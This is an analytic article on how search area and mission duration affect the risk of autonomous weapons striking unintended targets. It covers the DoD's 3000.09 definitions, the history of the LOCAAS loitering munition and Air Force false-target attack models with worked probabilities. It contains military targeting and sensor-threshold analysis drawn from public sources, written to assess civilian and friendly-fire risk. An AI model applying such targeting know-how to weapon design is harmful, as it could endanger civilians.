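# Unintended engagement risk in autonomous weapons: search area, mission duration and the chance of striking the wrong target

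## What an unintended engagement is, and why area and time matter

An unintended engagement is an attack that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to hit, whether friendly, civilian or neutral. The term comes from the United States military, which uses it mostly in policy on weapons that do some of their own aiming or searching. Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, dates the first mass-produced American weapon of this kind to May 1943, when the Mk-24 "Fido" entered combat. Fido was an air-dropped torpedo that used underwater microphones to find and follow German submarines.

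When a gunner fires at something in plain view, the chance of hitting the wrong thing depends mainly on the gunner's judgement and the gun's accuracy. When a weapon looks for its own target, that chance also depends on the search area and the mission duration. The search area, which soldiers often call a kill box, is the ground, sea or air within which the weapon may look for and attack a target. The mission duration is the time during which the weapon can attack without a new human decision. Both have determined the outcome of real programmes, including LOCAAS, a search munition the Pentagon did not field.

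### What the definition covers

The standard definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. An engagement is unintended when US forces use force against people or objects that their commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire) and the commander's intent allow. The first edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), counted only force "resulting in damage". Read literally, the newer wording also covers a missile that goes after an airliner and misses. The definition may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

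The unintended harm that soldiers fear most directly is harm to friendly forces. These incidents are called "blue-on-blue" when American forces hit their own units and "blue-on-green" when they hit allies or partners. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried rewrite of the directive could endanger both groups. His office published some of his questions, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had assessed the possibility that adversaries might deliberately cause or exploit such incidents to make the United States lose its bases and overflight rights abroad.

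Civilians are the second group at risk, and most of the record so far concerns human error. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and that people made most of the misidentifications. He also recalls the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew meant to fire at the aircraft on their screens but not at an airliner, so the definition only makes sense if intention refers to what people believed they were attacking.

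The same general words about persons and objects cover neutrals, such as a merchant ship from a country outside the war. Excessive collateral damage is different, because the weapon may strike its intended target while the blast kills more bystanders than the rules permit. Collateral damage that commanders foresaw and lawfully accepted does not count as an unintended engagement.

In its glossary, the Department of Defense defines minimising failures as making unintended engagements acceptably rare, and their effects acceptably small, while still achieving the mission's purpose. The aim is not to eliminate unintended engagements entirely, and the definition does not mean "never engaging targets". Somebody therefore has to estimate the risk and decide how much of it a mission justifies. The glossary also lists many causes of failure, including software errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated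 situations on the battlefield. Several of these can lead a weapon to attack the wrong target even when all its parts are working.

### From detection to attack

An attack is the last step in what the military calls a detect-to-engage sequence or kill chain. In a weapon that performs every step, the sequence is roughly as follows. The weapon travels to the place where its operators expect a target. A sensor (such as radar, infrared, sonar or a camera) detects something that differs from the background. Software follows the object if it moves, and classifies it. The weapon then either selects the object for attack or passes over it and keeps searching. If it selects the object, it steers towards it and detonates.

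People can keep control of any of these steps. For example, a weapon may find and track objects on its own, then show them to an operator who decides whether to fire. Most of the debate about unintended engagements concerns classification and selection, because a mistake in either sends an otherwise accurate weapon to the wrong target.

Automatic target recognition software compares what a sensor detects with stored or learned patterns and classifies it as a target or not. In the weapons that Work describes, the patterns form a library of approved targets, and the weapon will not attack an object that matches nothing in the library. This protects a hospital that looks like nothing in the library, but it does much less to protect a fuel lorry whose outline and heat resemble those of a missile launcher.

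The software can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real target, in which case the weapon flies on and may be wasted. It can also declare a false target, an object in the search area that resembles a proper target closely enough for the software to mistake it for one, and the weapon then attacks something its operators did not want to hit. Requiring a very close match before the weapon may attack reduces false attacks but increases missed targets, particularly when the real target is under a net or behind trees. Relaxing the match has the opposite effect. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors at once, but for any given sensor and software, designers still have to choose how close a match to require.

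Some wrong attacks involve no recognition error. Both sides in a war, and neutral armies nearby, may use the same model of tank. Correctly identifying the model does not establish whose tank it is or whether its crew is trying to surrender.

Newer weapons raise these concerns too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog. Officials on six of the projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The projects ranged from identifying targets to processing surveillance, so the figure suggests general unease rather than a count of recognition problems.

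### What the human has chosen at launch

American policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, attacks only targets or target groups a person has already selected. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets after activation without further human action. Work explains that a human chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its target after a human activates it.

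Under the Department of Defense's definition, a target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla. A model of tank doesn't qualify, so a weapon that will attack any tank of that model wherever it finds one is autonomous, even though a person put the model on its target list.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles that switch on their seekers only after launch. Their operators rely on training and tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the view is wide, or the missile has been flying for a while, something else may have moved into view. Area and time therefore matter for these weapons too, though they usually cover shorter distances and fly for minutes rather than hours.

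With an autonomous weapon the human has made a looser set of choices: where to send it, when to activate it, which types of object it may attack, how much ground it may search and for how long. Work reports that the US military has deliberately restricted such weapons by target class and by the size and duration of the search, and he divides them into three types:

- Static search weapons stay in one place and wait for a target to come within range, as the CAPTOR anti-submarine mine did.
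- Bounded search weapons travel through a prescribed area looking for a target whose exact position nobody knows; his examples are LOCAAS and an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile.
- Human-supervised weapons, such as the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems in their automatic modes, choose and attack targets while an operator watches and can override them.

These definitions are disputed. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the American definition and similar ones the "standard view", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. They object that it is too broad because it includes landmines, anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions, and many other weapons that armies have used for decades. The Pentagon's directive avoids part of this problem by excluding mines, although Work counts the CAPTOR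 mine as an autonomous weapon. For some years Britain used a much narrower definition. Its defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

A United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, which adds the capability to cause loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find that definition too broad as well, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, instead proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Some of the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 directive still defines an operator as a person, even though it dropped the word "human" before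 "operator".

A weapon's physical situation matters more than its label for estimating the risk of a wrong attack. A mine and a search drone can both attack without a new human decision, and for either one can ask how many objects will come within reach and for how long.

### Three ways the risk grows

Suppose, using an invented figure, that recognition software wrongly declares one in every thousand harmless objects a target. If the weapon passes ten such objects, the chance of at least one wrong declaration is about one in a hundred. If it passes five hundred, the chance is about four in ten. The risk rises because the weapon passes more objects, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases. This calculation assumes that each error is independent of the others, which is optimistic. If one common type of farm vehicle resembles a launcher, the software may be wrong about nearly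 every one of them.

This first source of risk, meeting more objects, can come from either a larger search area or a longer mission. For a weapon that flies over parked vehicles, the risk depends mainly on area, and a longer flight matters because it covers more ground. A mine searches the same patch throughout its life, so its risk depends on duration, as more traffic passes through. Square kilometres and hours are only stand-ins for the number of false targets, since a large search area over empty desert may contain fewer of them than a small one beside a market town.

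The longer a mission lasts, the more out of date the commander's information becomes. A commander who launches a weapon relies on a picture of the battlefield that was accurate when somebody last looked. After that the target can move, and the area in which it may now be, called the area of uncertainty, keeps growing. If the target can move in any direction at a steady top speed, doubling the delay quadruples that area. The weapon must then either search the whole of the larger area, encountering more objects along the way, or accept a greater chance of missing the target. Other traffic moves too, so a road that was empty at launch may an hour later carry refugees or a friendly column that has advanced faster than planned. If the real target has left the search area, every object the software then declares a target is a false one, however low its error rate.

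The remaining source of risk is an error that continues because nobody can correct it. This risk also depends on duration, specifically the time between one human decision and the next. A gun crew will normally stop when they see that they have hit the wrong lorry, but a weapon with no link to its operators will repeat its mistake until it runs out of time, fuel or ammunition. A munition with a single warhead can make the mistake only once, but twenty of them launched with the same faulty target library can make it twenty times. Supervision shortens the time between decisions, provided that the operator notices the error and has time to act. The Department of Defense includes this condition in its definition of a supervised weapon, whose operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

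Work expects AI to reduce misidentification and so save civilians and friendly troops. He may be right that better recognition software would lower the error rate. The Afghan figures show that people often misidentify targets, but not that software would have done better in the same places. The number of wrong declarations also depends on how many harmless objects the weapon encounters. If engineers cut the errors per object to a tenth and commanders respond by searching ground with ten times as many harmless objects, the expected number of wrong declarations stays the same.

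That leaves design limits, meaning restrictions built into the weapon or its permitted use, such as a boundary, a timer or a list of allowed target types. United States policy on autonomy in weapons calls for limits on both time and place. Commanders who want a searching weapon usually want it for targets that hide or move, and a tight boundary or a short timer gives those targets a better chance of escaping. A limit can also fail, for example when the boundary encloses the wrong ground or the timer does not stop the weapon. In practice, assessing any weapon of this kind means asking which limit its designers or commanders set on area, time or target type, and whether it worked.

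## LOCAAS, the search munition the Pentagon did not field

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud ballistic missiles from launchers mounted on lorries. A crew would drive out of hiding, fire from a spot it had surveyed in advance and disappear before aircraft could arrive. Coalition aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers. That was probably four times as many as Iraq owned, according to Barry Watts's 2007 history of guided weapons for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute. Researchers who later studied the air campaign could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any.

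The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was meant for targets like these. It was a winged munition about 80 to 90 centimetres long, with a small jet engine. It could fly to the area where a launcher was probably hiding, search the ground and attack without further instructions. Watts thought that aircraft releasing such munitions in large numbers could do much to solve the Scud problem.

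LOCAAS is slightly older than the Gulf War, although Work describes it as a product of that war. The Air Force briefed contractors on the project in June 1998, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, put the slides online as *LOCAAS Industry Day* (1998). One slide, FAS's *Background*, dates the start of development to 1990. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (2006), an entry in an online directory of American missiles, says the "AA" in the name originally stood for "Anti-Armour". The weapon therefore began as a way to attack tanks, and its designers later added missile launchers and air defence vehicles as targets.

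### How it found a target

An aircraft would release LOCAAS from beyond the range of air defences. The munition would then unfold its wings, start its engine and follow a programmed route using satellite navigation. Over the search area, it would fly at a height of about 230 metres and a speed of about 370 kilometres an hour while a laser radar scanned the ground.

A laser radar sends out pulses of light and times their reflections to measure the distance to each point they hit, producing a three-dimensional picture of the objects below. The LOCAAS software compared each shape with a library of target shapes. *Smack 'em Flattens Targets*, an article by Clarence Robinson from early 2006, describes a closely related seeker on an Army missile that measured objects in steps of about 15 centimetres and rejected anything too small to be a target. Once the LOCAAS software had selected a target,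 it set how the warhead would explode according to whether the target was armoured or soft.

Three-dimensional shape is a more stable clue than heat, which changes with the weather and with how recently somebody ran the engine.

### How far it could fly and how much ground it could search

LOCAAS carried fuel for about 30 minutes of flight, including both the journey and the search, so the area it could search depended on how far it had to fly first. Graham Warwick reported in Flight International in late 1998 that the Air Force wanted a range of 185 kilometres and the ability to search 50 square kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres. FAS's *ATD Objectives*, another slide from the 1998 briefing, lists the same search area and a search rate of 4 square kilometres a minute.

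These figures are consistent. At its design speed, the weapon needed about 16 minutes to fly 100 kilometres, leaving nearly 14 minutes to search about 55 square kilometres. The 185-kilometre range is roughly how far it could fly in half an hour without searching.

Other sources give larger search areas. Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System* gives 25 square nautical miles. FAS's *Critical Targets*, also from the briefing, gives 100 square nautical miles for a dispenser of four weapons, which is also 25 each. FAS's 1999 web page, *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, gives 33 square nautical miles. Work wrote that LOCAAS could fly out as far as 70 miles and search a kill box of 62 square miles, or a larger one if the targets were closer, because it would have more fuel left. The last column below shows how long each search would take at the 1998 rate.

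| Source | Area as published | Square kilometres | Minutes of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick; Watts | 50 square kilometres | 50 | 12.5 |
| Defense Update | 25 square nautical miles | 86 | 21 |
| FAS | 33 square nautical miles | 113 | 28 |
| Work | 62 square miles | 161 | 40 |

The weapon could have searched 86 square kilometres if the target was only about 50 kilometres away. The 1999 web page may contain an error, since 33 ordinary square miles equal 25 square nautical miles. Work's box is harder to explain, because searching it would take longer than the weapon could stay in the air, even without counting the flight out. His only citation for LOCAAS is to Watts, who gives a search area of 50 square kilometres (about 19 square miles) and a standoff range of 100 kilometres (62 miles). Work may have used the range figure to describe the search area.

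LOCAAS could use any fuel left after the journey to search, so a launch close to the target could expose more than twice as much ground as a launch from 100 kilometres away, unless the planners set a smaller search area. Air Force researchers built mathematical models of how false attacks increase with the area searched.

### The flight tests

The first tests of the recognition system used an unpowered glider. Warwick reported that in October 1998 the glider picked one of three Scud launchers out of an array of tanks. Major Mark Hunter, the programme director, said it was the launcher his team had predicted from the conditions of the glider's release.

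That December the Air Force gave Lockheed Martin a $32.9 million contract to build and demonstrate the powered version. FAS's *ATD Success* lists three required demonstration flights. The first was against a Scud launcher surrounded by "confusers", other vehicles that testers use to mislead the software. The second was against a launcher with no missile on it, which is harder because it looks more like an ordinary lorry, and the third was against an air defence vehicle.

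The powered weapon flew in February 2002, mainly to test navigation. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* dates the first complete test, in which the weapon searched for a target and destroyed it, to March 2003. In October of that year, Lockheed Martin (2003) announced a flight in which the weapon was released at high altitude, unfolded its wings, started its engine and flew to an area containing the intended target and several objects that could be mistaken for it. It photographed the right vehicle with a camera carried in place of the warhead. Defense Update describes a test in which LOCAAS detected T-72 tanks, ignored them as low priority and then engaged an SA-8, a Soviet-designed air defence vehicle. By November 2005, LOCAAS had made five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead, according to AeroSpace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005).

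Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006), in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system*, report three free flights in which the seeker and software found, identified and tracked ground targets. This is a good record, but three successes in three attempts are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 63 per cent. The testers also chose the ground and the objects that could be mistaken for targets, and a real search area would contain farm machinery, fuel lorries and other things they might not have thought of.

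Most of the evidence about recognition therefore had to come from flights in which an aircraft carried the seeker without releasing it. Savage and colleagues report four such tests, which supplied "sequestered" data, meaning data that the evaluators withheld from the software's developers. Withholding the data was sensible, because developers can otherwise tune software to the examples used to judge it. Lockheed Martin's 2003 announcement did not include a false target attack rate, and without one an outsider could not estimate how the weapon would perform over 50 square kilometres of inhabited country.

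### The data link

Watts writes that after the powered demonstration began, the Air Force insisted on a data link, a two-way radio connection that would let a person stay involved after launch. He contrasts LOCAAS with a laser-guided bomb, which usually falls for less than 30 seconds, during which its operator can still switch off the guiding laser. The original LOCAAS would have flown for up to half an hour with nobody able to stop it.

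Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory flew a version of LOCAAS with a data link on 21 October 2005. AeroSpace News reports that the weapon covered more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes and used its seeker to identify and report targets. An Air Force operator with a laptop, connected through the Globalstar satellite network, then redirected it to a moving vehicle that was not in its original plan. The operator could also order it to break off or abort. Part of the test was simulated. A computer model of a surveillance network supplied the vehicle's approximate position, and three other munitions existed only in software.

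The abort command let the operator stop an attack. A stricter arrangement makes the weapon wait for approval, and the Army's sister missile, the Loitering Attack Missile (LAM), was to have that option. Steve Altman, an executive on the programme, told Robinson that LAM would report a target's location and then wait for instructions. The difference matters most when the link fails. If an enemy jams it, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, but one that attacks unless somebody stops it is fully autonomous again, with all the original risk.

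Work accepts that a data link could have solved the problem of unintended engagements, but writes that it would have added cost and "new operational vulnerabilities". Watts explains one of these vulnerabilities in a footnote. LOCAAS recognized targets itself, so it did not need a high-capacity link in the final phase of an attack, and an enemy had no link to jam. Putting an operator back into the sequence gave up part of that advantage.

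LAM would send still images of about 50 kilobytes instead of video, which eased the load on the network but gave the operator less to judge by. A weapon flying at 370 kilometres an hour travels about three kilometres in 30 seconds, so if the operator needed that long to decide, the weapon would have to circle back, using fuel intended for the search. Savage and colleagues envisaged one operator monitoring several munitions at once, but FAS lists a load of 192 for a single B-2 bomber. A small crew probably could not have examined every target that so many weapons reported.

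The Air Force originally aimed to pay $33,000 per weapon in 1998 dollars, assuming it bought 12,000. In November 2005, weeks after the test with the operator, Lockheed Martin's programme manager told Watts to expect about $75,000, assuming an order of 50,000. The price had more than doubled, even though larger orders usually make each unit cheaper. Neither Work nor Watts gives a price for the link, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from it.

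### Why the programme ended

LOCAAS ended without a dramatic cancellation. In early 2006 Robinson reported that the laboratory's programme would end in the middle of the year. That September, *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* still described a decision to buy the weapon as pending, and in March 2007 Watts wrote that the Air Force seemed ready to let it lapse.

Work wrote in 2021 that the weapon "never was fielded" because the Defense Department's leaders feared it was too likely to cause unintended engagements, particularly over larger search areas or on longer missions. He presents the case as evidence that the US military will give up a promising weapon when it judges the risk too great.

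Work's account deserves attention because he was Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, but he wrote it some fifteen years after the events. According to his biography, he retired from the Marine Corps in 2001, then worked at CSBA, the institute that published Watts's history, and became Under Secretary of the Navy only in 2009. He also supports his explanation with language from Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and cannot have influenced a decision made around 2006.

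The pages of Watts that Work cites support only part of Work's account. Watts blamed a "cultural reluctance" among senior military leaders to let software make attack decisions, "even within an area as small as 50 square kilometers", and presented this as his own inference. He did not write that the leaders' concern increased with the area or the length of the mission, and Work is the only source for that detail.

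No named Air Force or Pentagon official is known to have said at the time that the risk of unintended engagements was the reason for not buying LOCAAS. Officials did acknowledge the risk as a design problem. In the 1998 briefing, FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* lists advanced recognition software as necessary to limit false alarms during wide-area search, and FAS's *LOCAAS Meets Warfighter Needs* connects robust recognition with restrictions on collateral damage. Colonel Thomas Masiello, who headed the laboratory's munitions work, praised the weapon for much the same capability that would worry a sceptic, promising in *Lockheed Martin's LOCAAS Successful in Flight Test* (2002) that it would "take out any planned targets that appear in that predetermined area".

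The Air Force's demand for a data link is the best evidence from the period for Work's explanation, but it may have had another motive. *Integrated Fire Support* (2004), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, called for low-cost seekers and data links against armoured and moving targets. A link helps a weapon follow a target that has driven away, and the 2005 test used it for that purpose.

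A lack of money is the best documented of the rival explanations. About a year before the demonstration contract was due to end in December 2001, Flight International reported that Lockheed Martin was asking the Air Force to reorganise the project to cover a funding shortfall. The company wanted about $15 million to extend the demonstration and claimed this would save $300 million later. In mid-2002 Guy Norris reported from the test base in Florida that plans to fly LOCAAS on a fighter also depended on more funding. The unit price is a less convincing explanation. Watts considered the weapon a bargain compared with a cruise missile even at $100,000, although 50,000 of them at $75,000 each would have cost $3.75 billion.

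LOCAAS also faced competition within its own programme, because in 1998 the Air Force decided to combine it with a small satellite-guided bomb under a shared budget. LOCAAS began with strong support from Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter and bomber units and, according to FAS's *Powered LOCAAS ATD*, ranked it first among its weapons demonstrations. Demand for weapons against mobile targets also continued, and Kosan, in a study of Air Force precision weapons, argued that recent operations had shown a need for them. By 2006, however, the Air Force was running a competition for a second version of the small bomb that could hit moving targets, and Lockheed Martin was working on that bomb as a subcontractor to Boeing.

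Doubts about the sensor probably mattered less. In early 2005 Peter La Franchi reported that Lockheed Martin had dropped a plan to reuse the LOCAAS laser radar in a successor, the Surveilling Miniature Attack Cruise Missile (SMACM). The company chose a seeker that combined radar, infrared and laser guidance, and said this followed a trend in the Air Force. Robinson reports that the new seeker had the advantage of being able to find moving targets in rain. Neither article attributes the change to false targets, and Watts considered the recognition software surprisingly successful. Lockheed Martin also continued to develop the laser radar for the Army, and DefenceTalk later reported a version that searched ground 174 per cent faster than the LOCAAS seeker.

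The histories of two related missiles, SMACM and LAM, help test Work's explanation. SMACM had a two-way data link and could fly for more than two hours, four times as long as LOCAAS, yet in early 2006 the US government was not funding it. LAM would obey an operator's commands, and the Army stopped funding it too. Watts took the loss of LAM as a second sign that leaders distrusted autonomous weapons, while conceding that cost may have contributed. LAM is weak evidence of that distrust because it could wait for a person's instructions. If autonomy had been the main obstacle, both missiles should have done better than LOCAAS, and neither did. Most likely, unease about autonomy helped persuade the Air Force to demand a data link, and a tight budget and a rival bomb then kept LOCAAS out of production even though the link had worked in its test.

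## The Air Force models of search area and false attacks

While Lockheed Martin was flying LOCAAS, researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school, were calculating how often such a weapon would attack the wrong target. In *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, Rosario (2007) traces their work to a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc. Analysts had traditionally rated a munition by its probability of kill, the chance that a single shot destroys the target. Jacques and Leblanc objected that this measure leaves out the search. A munition that has to cover tens of square kilometres may never reach its target, or may use its only warhead on something else.

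By 2007 Jacques, his colleague Meir Pachter and several students had developed the idea into a family of mathematical models. The munitions directorate of the laboratory behind LOCAAS sponsored one of the student theses, but the models describe a generic weapon and use example numbers rather than measurements.

### False targets and the false target attack rate

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, uses "false target" for anything that could fool the recognition software. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, counts non-combatants, decoys and objects of little military value among false targets. A false attack in these models is therefore not quite the same as an unintended engagement, since hitting an enemy decoy wastes a munition but harms nobody the operators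 meant to spare. Kish imagines the headline after an autonomous weapon destroys a school bus, and Rosario mentions a hospital, but the formulas weight both the same as a decoy.

The calculation needs three quantities. The density of false targets, *a*, is their average number per square kilometre. The area searched, *A*, is the width of the strip the sensor covers multiplied by the weapon's speed and search time. At LOCAAS's design speed, a search rate of 4 square kilometres a minute implies a strip about 650 metres wide. The probability that the software classifies a false target as real when the weapon encounters it is *q*.

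Multiplying *q* by *a* gives the false target attack rate, the expected number of attacks on false targets per square kilometre searched. A munition with one warhead can attack only once, so Jacques counts the targets it would report if it kept flying without attacking. The rate depends on the place as well as the weapon. He expects it to be much lower for a munition looking for a Scud launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van around a highway intersection. He writes that earlier analyses had found this rate to be the most important single factor in whether such munitions succeed.

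### Deriving the formula

Suppose the real target has left and the search area contains only false targets, scattered at random. We can divide the area into *n* equal patches, each so small that it almost never holds more than one false target.

1. Each patch covers *A/n* square kilometres, so the chance that it holds a false target is *aA/n*.
2. The software mistakes that object for a real target with probability *q*, so the chance of a false attack in any one patch is *qaA/n*.
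3. The chance of crossing one patch without a false attack is 1 − *qaA/n*.
4. To finish the search without a false attack, the weapon must get through all *n* patches. If they are independent of one another, the chance of that is (1 − *qaA/n*) multiplied by itself *n* times.
5. As the patches become smaller and more numerous, this product approaches exp(−*qaA*), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −*qaA*.

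The chance of a false attack is whatever remains:

**P(false attack, no real target present) = 1 − exp(−*qaA*)**

When *qaA* is small, the risk is almost equal to *qaA*, so doubling the area nearly doubles the risk. The curve flattens as *qaA* grows, because a probability cannot exceed one.

The formula can be applied to the search areas that writers have attributed to LOCAAS. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, treats false-attack rates below 0.005 per square kilometre as low. At 0.005, a weapon would make an average of one false attack for every 200 square kilometres it searched. In Work's kill box of 62 square miles, or 161 square kilometres, *qaA* would be about 0.8 and the chance of a false attack about 55 per cent with no real target present. In the 50 square kilometres that Watts and Warwick give, the chance would be about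 22 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent in the larger box would require a rate of about one false attack per 3,100 square kilometres. A rate that an Air Force researcher called low could therefore still alarm a commander if the box were large. These calculations are ours, and 0.005 is an illustrative rate, not one measured for LOCAAS.

### One target among twenty-five false ones

When a real target is present, the weapon uses its warhead on the first object it declares a target, whether the declaration is right or wrong. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) works through a case with one real target, equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and an expected 25 false targets. If the weapon reaches the real target, the software recognises it with probability 0.723. In this case *q* is about 0.0254, so the weapon misjudges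 roughly one false target in 39, and *qaA* is 0.636.

The chance of a correct attack is the recognition probability multiplied by (1 − exp(−*qaA*)) / *qaA*. The second factor is the chance that the weapon reaches the target without having already attacked a false one, averaged over all the places where the target might be. Here it is 0.74, and 0.74 times 0.723 gives 0.535. The weapon attacks nothing if it fails to recognise the real target (0.277) and mistakes no false target for a real one (0.529), which happens with probability 0.147. The remaining 0.318 is the probability of a false attack, so a weapon that errs on fewer than 3 per cent of false targets still attacks one in almost a third of its missions.

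The table shows the effect of changing the area while the density and the software stay the same. We calculated the half-area and double-area rows and the whole last column from the same formulas.

| Area | False targets expected | Correct attack | False attack | False attack if no real target is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| As published | 25 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
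| Double | 50 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

When the search area is doubled, the weapon is more likely to attack a false target than its real one. The figures in the last column are higher throughout because, when a real target is present, the warhead sometimes hits it instead of something else. Scud crews tried to leave before anyone could strike back, so a weapon sent after them would often have searched an area with no target in it.

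The middle columns assume that the real target is certainly inside the search area, even after the area is halved. Jacques states this assumption and says that where it fails, the chance of success must be multiplied by the probability that the target is inside. If a planner halves the area without learning more about the target's position, the target will be outside it half the time. By our calculation, the chance of a correct attack then falls to 0.31, and the chance of a false one is 0.23 rather than 0.18. A smaller area still reduces false attacks, but it improves the weapon's performance only if the planner has better information about where the target is.

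The number of real targets also matters. In another case, Kish and colleagues scatter about five real targets among 50 false ones. With the threshold that gives the most correct attacks, the probability of a correct attack is 0.793 and that of a false attack is 0.161, because the weapon usually meets and recognises a real target before it makes a mistake. A tank formation is more like this case, while a lone missile launcher is more like the earlier one, so LOCAAS faced a harder problem when its intended targets changed from tanks to launchers.

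### What a stricter threshold costs

The recognition probability and *q* are not separate choices. Both depend on how close a match the software requires before it declares a target. Kish and colleagues link them with a curve that engineers call a receiver operating characteristic. If *p* is the probability of recognising a real target, then

***q* = *p* / (*p* + *c*(1 − *p*))**

where *c* measures the quality of the sensor and software. At *c* = 1 the weapon is no better than a coin at telling targets from other objects, and larger values are better. Their examples all use 100. Along that curve, raising *p* from 0.563 to 0.723 doubles *q* from about 0.013 to 0.025. Raising it to 0.9 brings *q* to 0.083, and a weapon that never misses a real target attacks every false one as well.

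In the worked example, the value of 0.723 produces the most correct attacks when there is no limit on false ones. With a looser threshold of *p* = 0.9, by our arithmetic, correct attacks fall to 0.38 and false attacks rise to 0.61, because the munition has usually been used up before it reaches the target. Up to a point, then, avoiding false attacks benefits a commander who cares only about destroying the target, as well as bystanders.

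Beyond that point, reducing false attacks also reduces correct ones, though only modestly at first. If the mission planner caps the chance of a false attack at 0.2, the best threshold gives *p* = 0.563 and a correct-attack probability of 0.483. The cap lowers the chance of a false attack by about 12 percentage points and the chance of a correct one by about 5. This is better than halving the box without knowing more about where the target is, which gives a lower chance of a correct attack (0.31) and a higher chance of a false one (0.23). However, the cap is less effective than halving the box because somebody has located the target more precisely.

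Some combinations of success and risk can't be achieved at any threshold. Kish describes a hypothetical commander who wants more than a 0.50 chance of hitting a target and less than a 0.30 chance of hitting anything false. Using a map of false-target density and a curve for the sensor, the analysts in the example find that no setting satisfies both demands, even if the vehicle carries several warheads. The commander has to accept a higher chance of a false attack, accept a lower chance of hitting the target, or find another way to attack it.

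The clearest argument in these papers for limiting the search area comes from a case in which planners know roughly where the target is. Kish and colleagues place it near the centre of a circle, with a standard deviation of 0.5 units of distance in each direction, and have the munition spiral outwards to a radius of 5. Across almost all of that circle, the target is very unlikely to be present, but false targets are as common as they are near the centre. With false attacks capped at 0.2 and a fixed threshold, the software has to be so strict that the chance of a correct attack falls to 0.057. By our arithmetic, cutting the radius to 1 under the same cap raises that chance to about 0.55. When the researchers let the threshold vary with distance from the centre, the best solution limited the search area by switching the sensor off beyond a certain radius, which shrank as the cap was tightened.

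When the threshold can vary over time, targets and false targets are evenly mixed, and false attacks are not capped, the best schedule loosens the threshold as the flight goes on, until in the last part of the mission the munition would attack every object it met. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. It follows from what they chose to maximise, because a munition that runs out of fuel has achieved nothing, and a last-minute guess carries no penalty unless false attacks are counted. A tight cap on false attacks keeps the threshold almost constant. In the single-target case, the varying threshold was never more than 3.4 per cent better than the best fixed one, so a designer would lose very little by fixing the threshold.

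### Second looks by other munitions

Dunkel tested another way to reduce false attacks. He simulated eight munitions searching overlapping strips for several targets. The software mistook a false target for a real one with probability 0.2, far more often than in the example above, and each attack on a real target destroyed it half the time. In one arrangement, every munition acted alone. In another, which he called cooperative classification, no munition could attack a possible target until the one that found it had made another pass or another munition had also looked at it. The table gives the average results per mission.

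| False target attack rate (per square km) | False attacks, acting alone | False attacks, with second looks | Targets destroyed, acting alone | Targets destroyed, with second looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 2.35 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| 0.02 | 3.72 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 1.78 |

Second looks cut false attacks to roughly an eighth or less at every rate. With second looks, munitions destroyed slightly fewer targets when false targets were rare, because they spent time checking instead of searching, and more when false targets were common. When munitions shared target reports and could attack what others had found without the stricter classification, they destroyed fewer targets than munitions acting alone. At the highest rate, they did so badly that the best settings kept them from attacking anything.

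Jacques reached a similar result with two munitions following the same path. Requiring both to agree lowered the chance of recognising a real target from 0.8 to 0.64. With a highly lethal warhead and a high false target attack rate of 0.05, the chance of mission success still rose from 0.204 to 0.485. At a rate of 0.005, it fell from 0.723 to 0.703.

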